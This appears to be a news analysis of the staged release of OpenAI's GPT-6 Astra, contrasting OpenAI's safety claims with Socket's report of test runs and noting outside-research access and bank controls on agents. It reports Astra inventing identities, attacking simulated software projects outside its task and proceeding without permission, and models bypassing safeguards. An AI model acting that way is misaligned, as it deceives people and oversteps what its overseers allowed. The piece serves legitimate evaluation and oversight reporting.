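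OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages from 3 September, starting with a limited group of organisations. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions that nobody asked for, and the model's system card adds that it is better at staying within its authorised scope.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes external evaluations in which Astra invented identities and attacked simulated software projects outside its task. Sometimes it asked for permission and went ahead without getting it. OpenAI reported these evaluations in the system card, but Socket points out that the launch announcement left them out.

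Both accounts could be right, because Astra may overstep less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and still do so in a difficult hacking test. Astra is also better at hacking, so the attacks it attempts are more likely to succeed. The outside tests suggest that better training has not removed the tendency behind the July attack.

OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, study its unreleased models and training data. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can examine only models and periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold some material. Researchers with this access could still run the same impossible tasks with the old and new safeguards, in a properly isolated system, and publish how often agents overstep their limits.

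Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several American banks are already restricting what their own agents can reach and preparing to operate without the agents if they have to shut them down. The banks are also limiting how long agents can keep working, which makes sense because OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer. No bank has had an incident of this kind, either before or since the new limits, so we can't yet tell whether the limits work.
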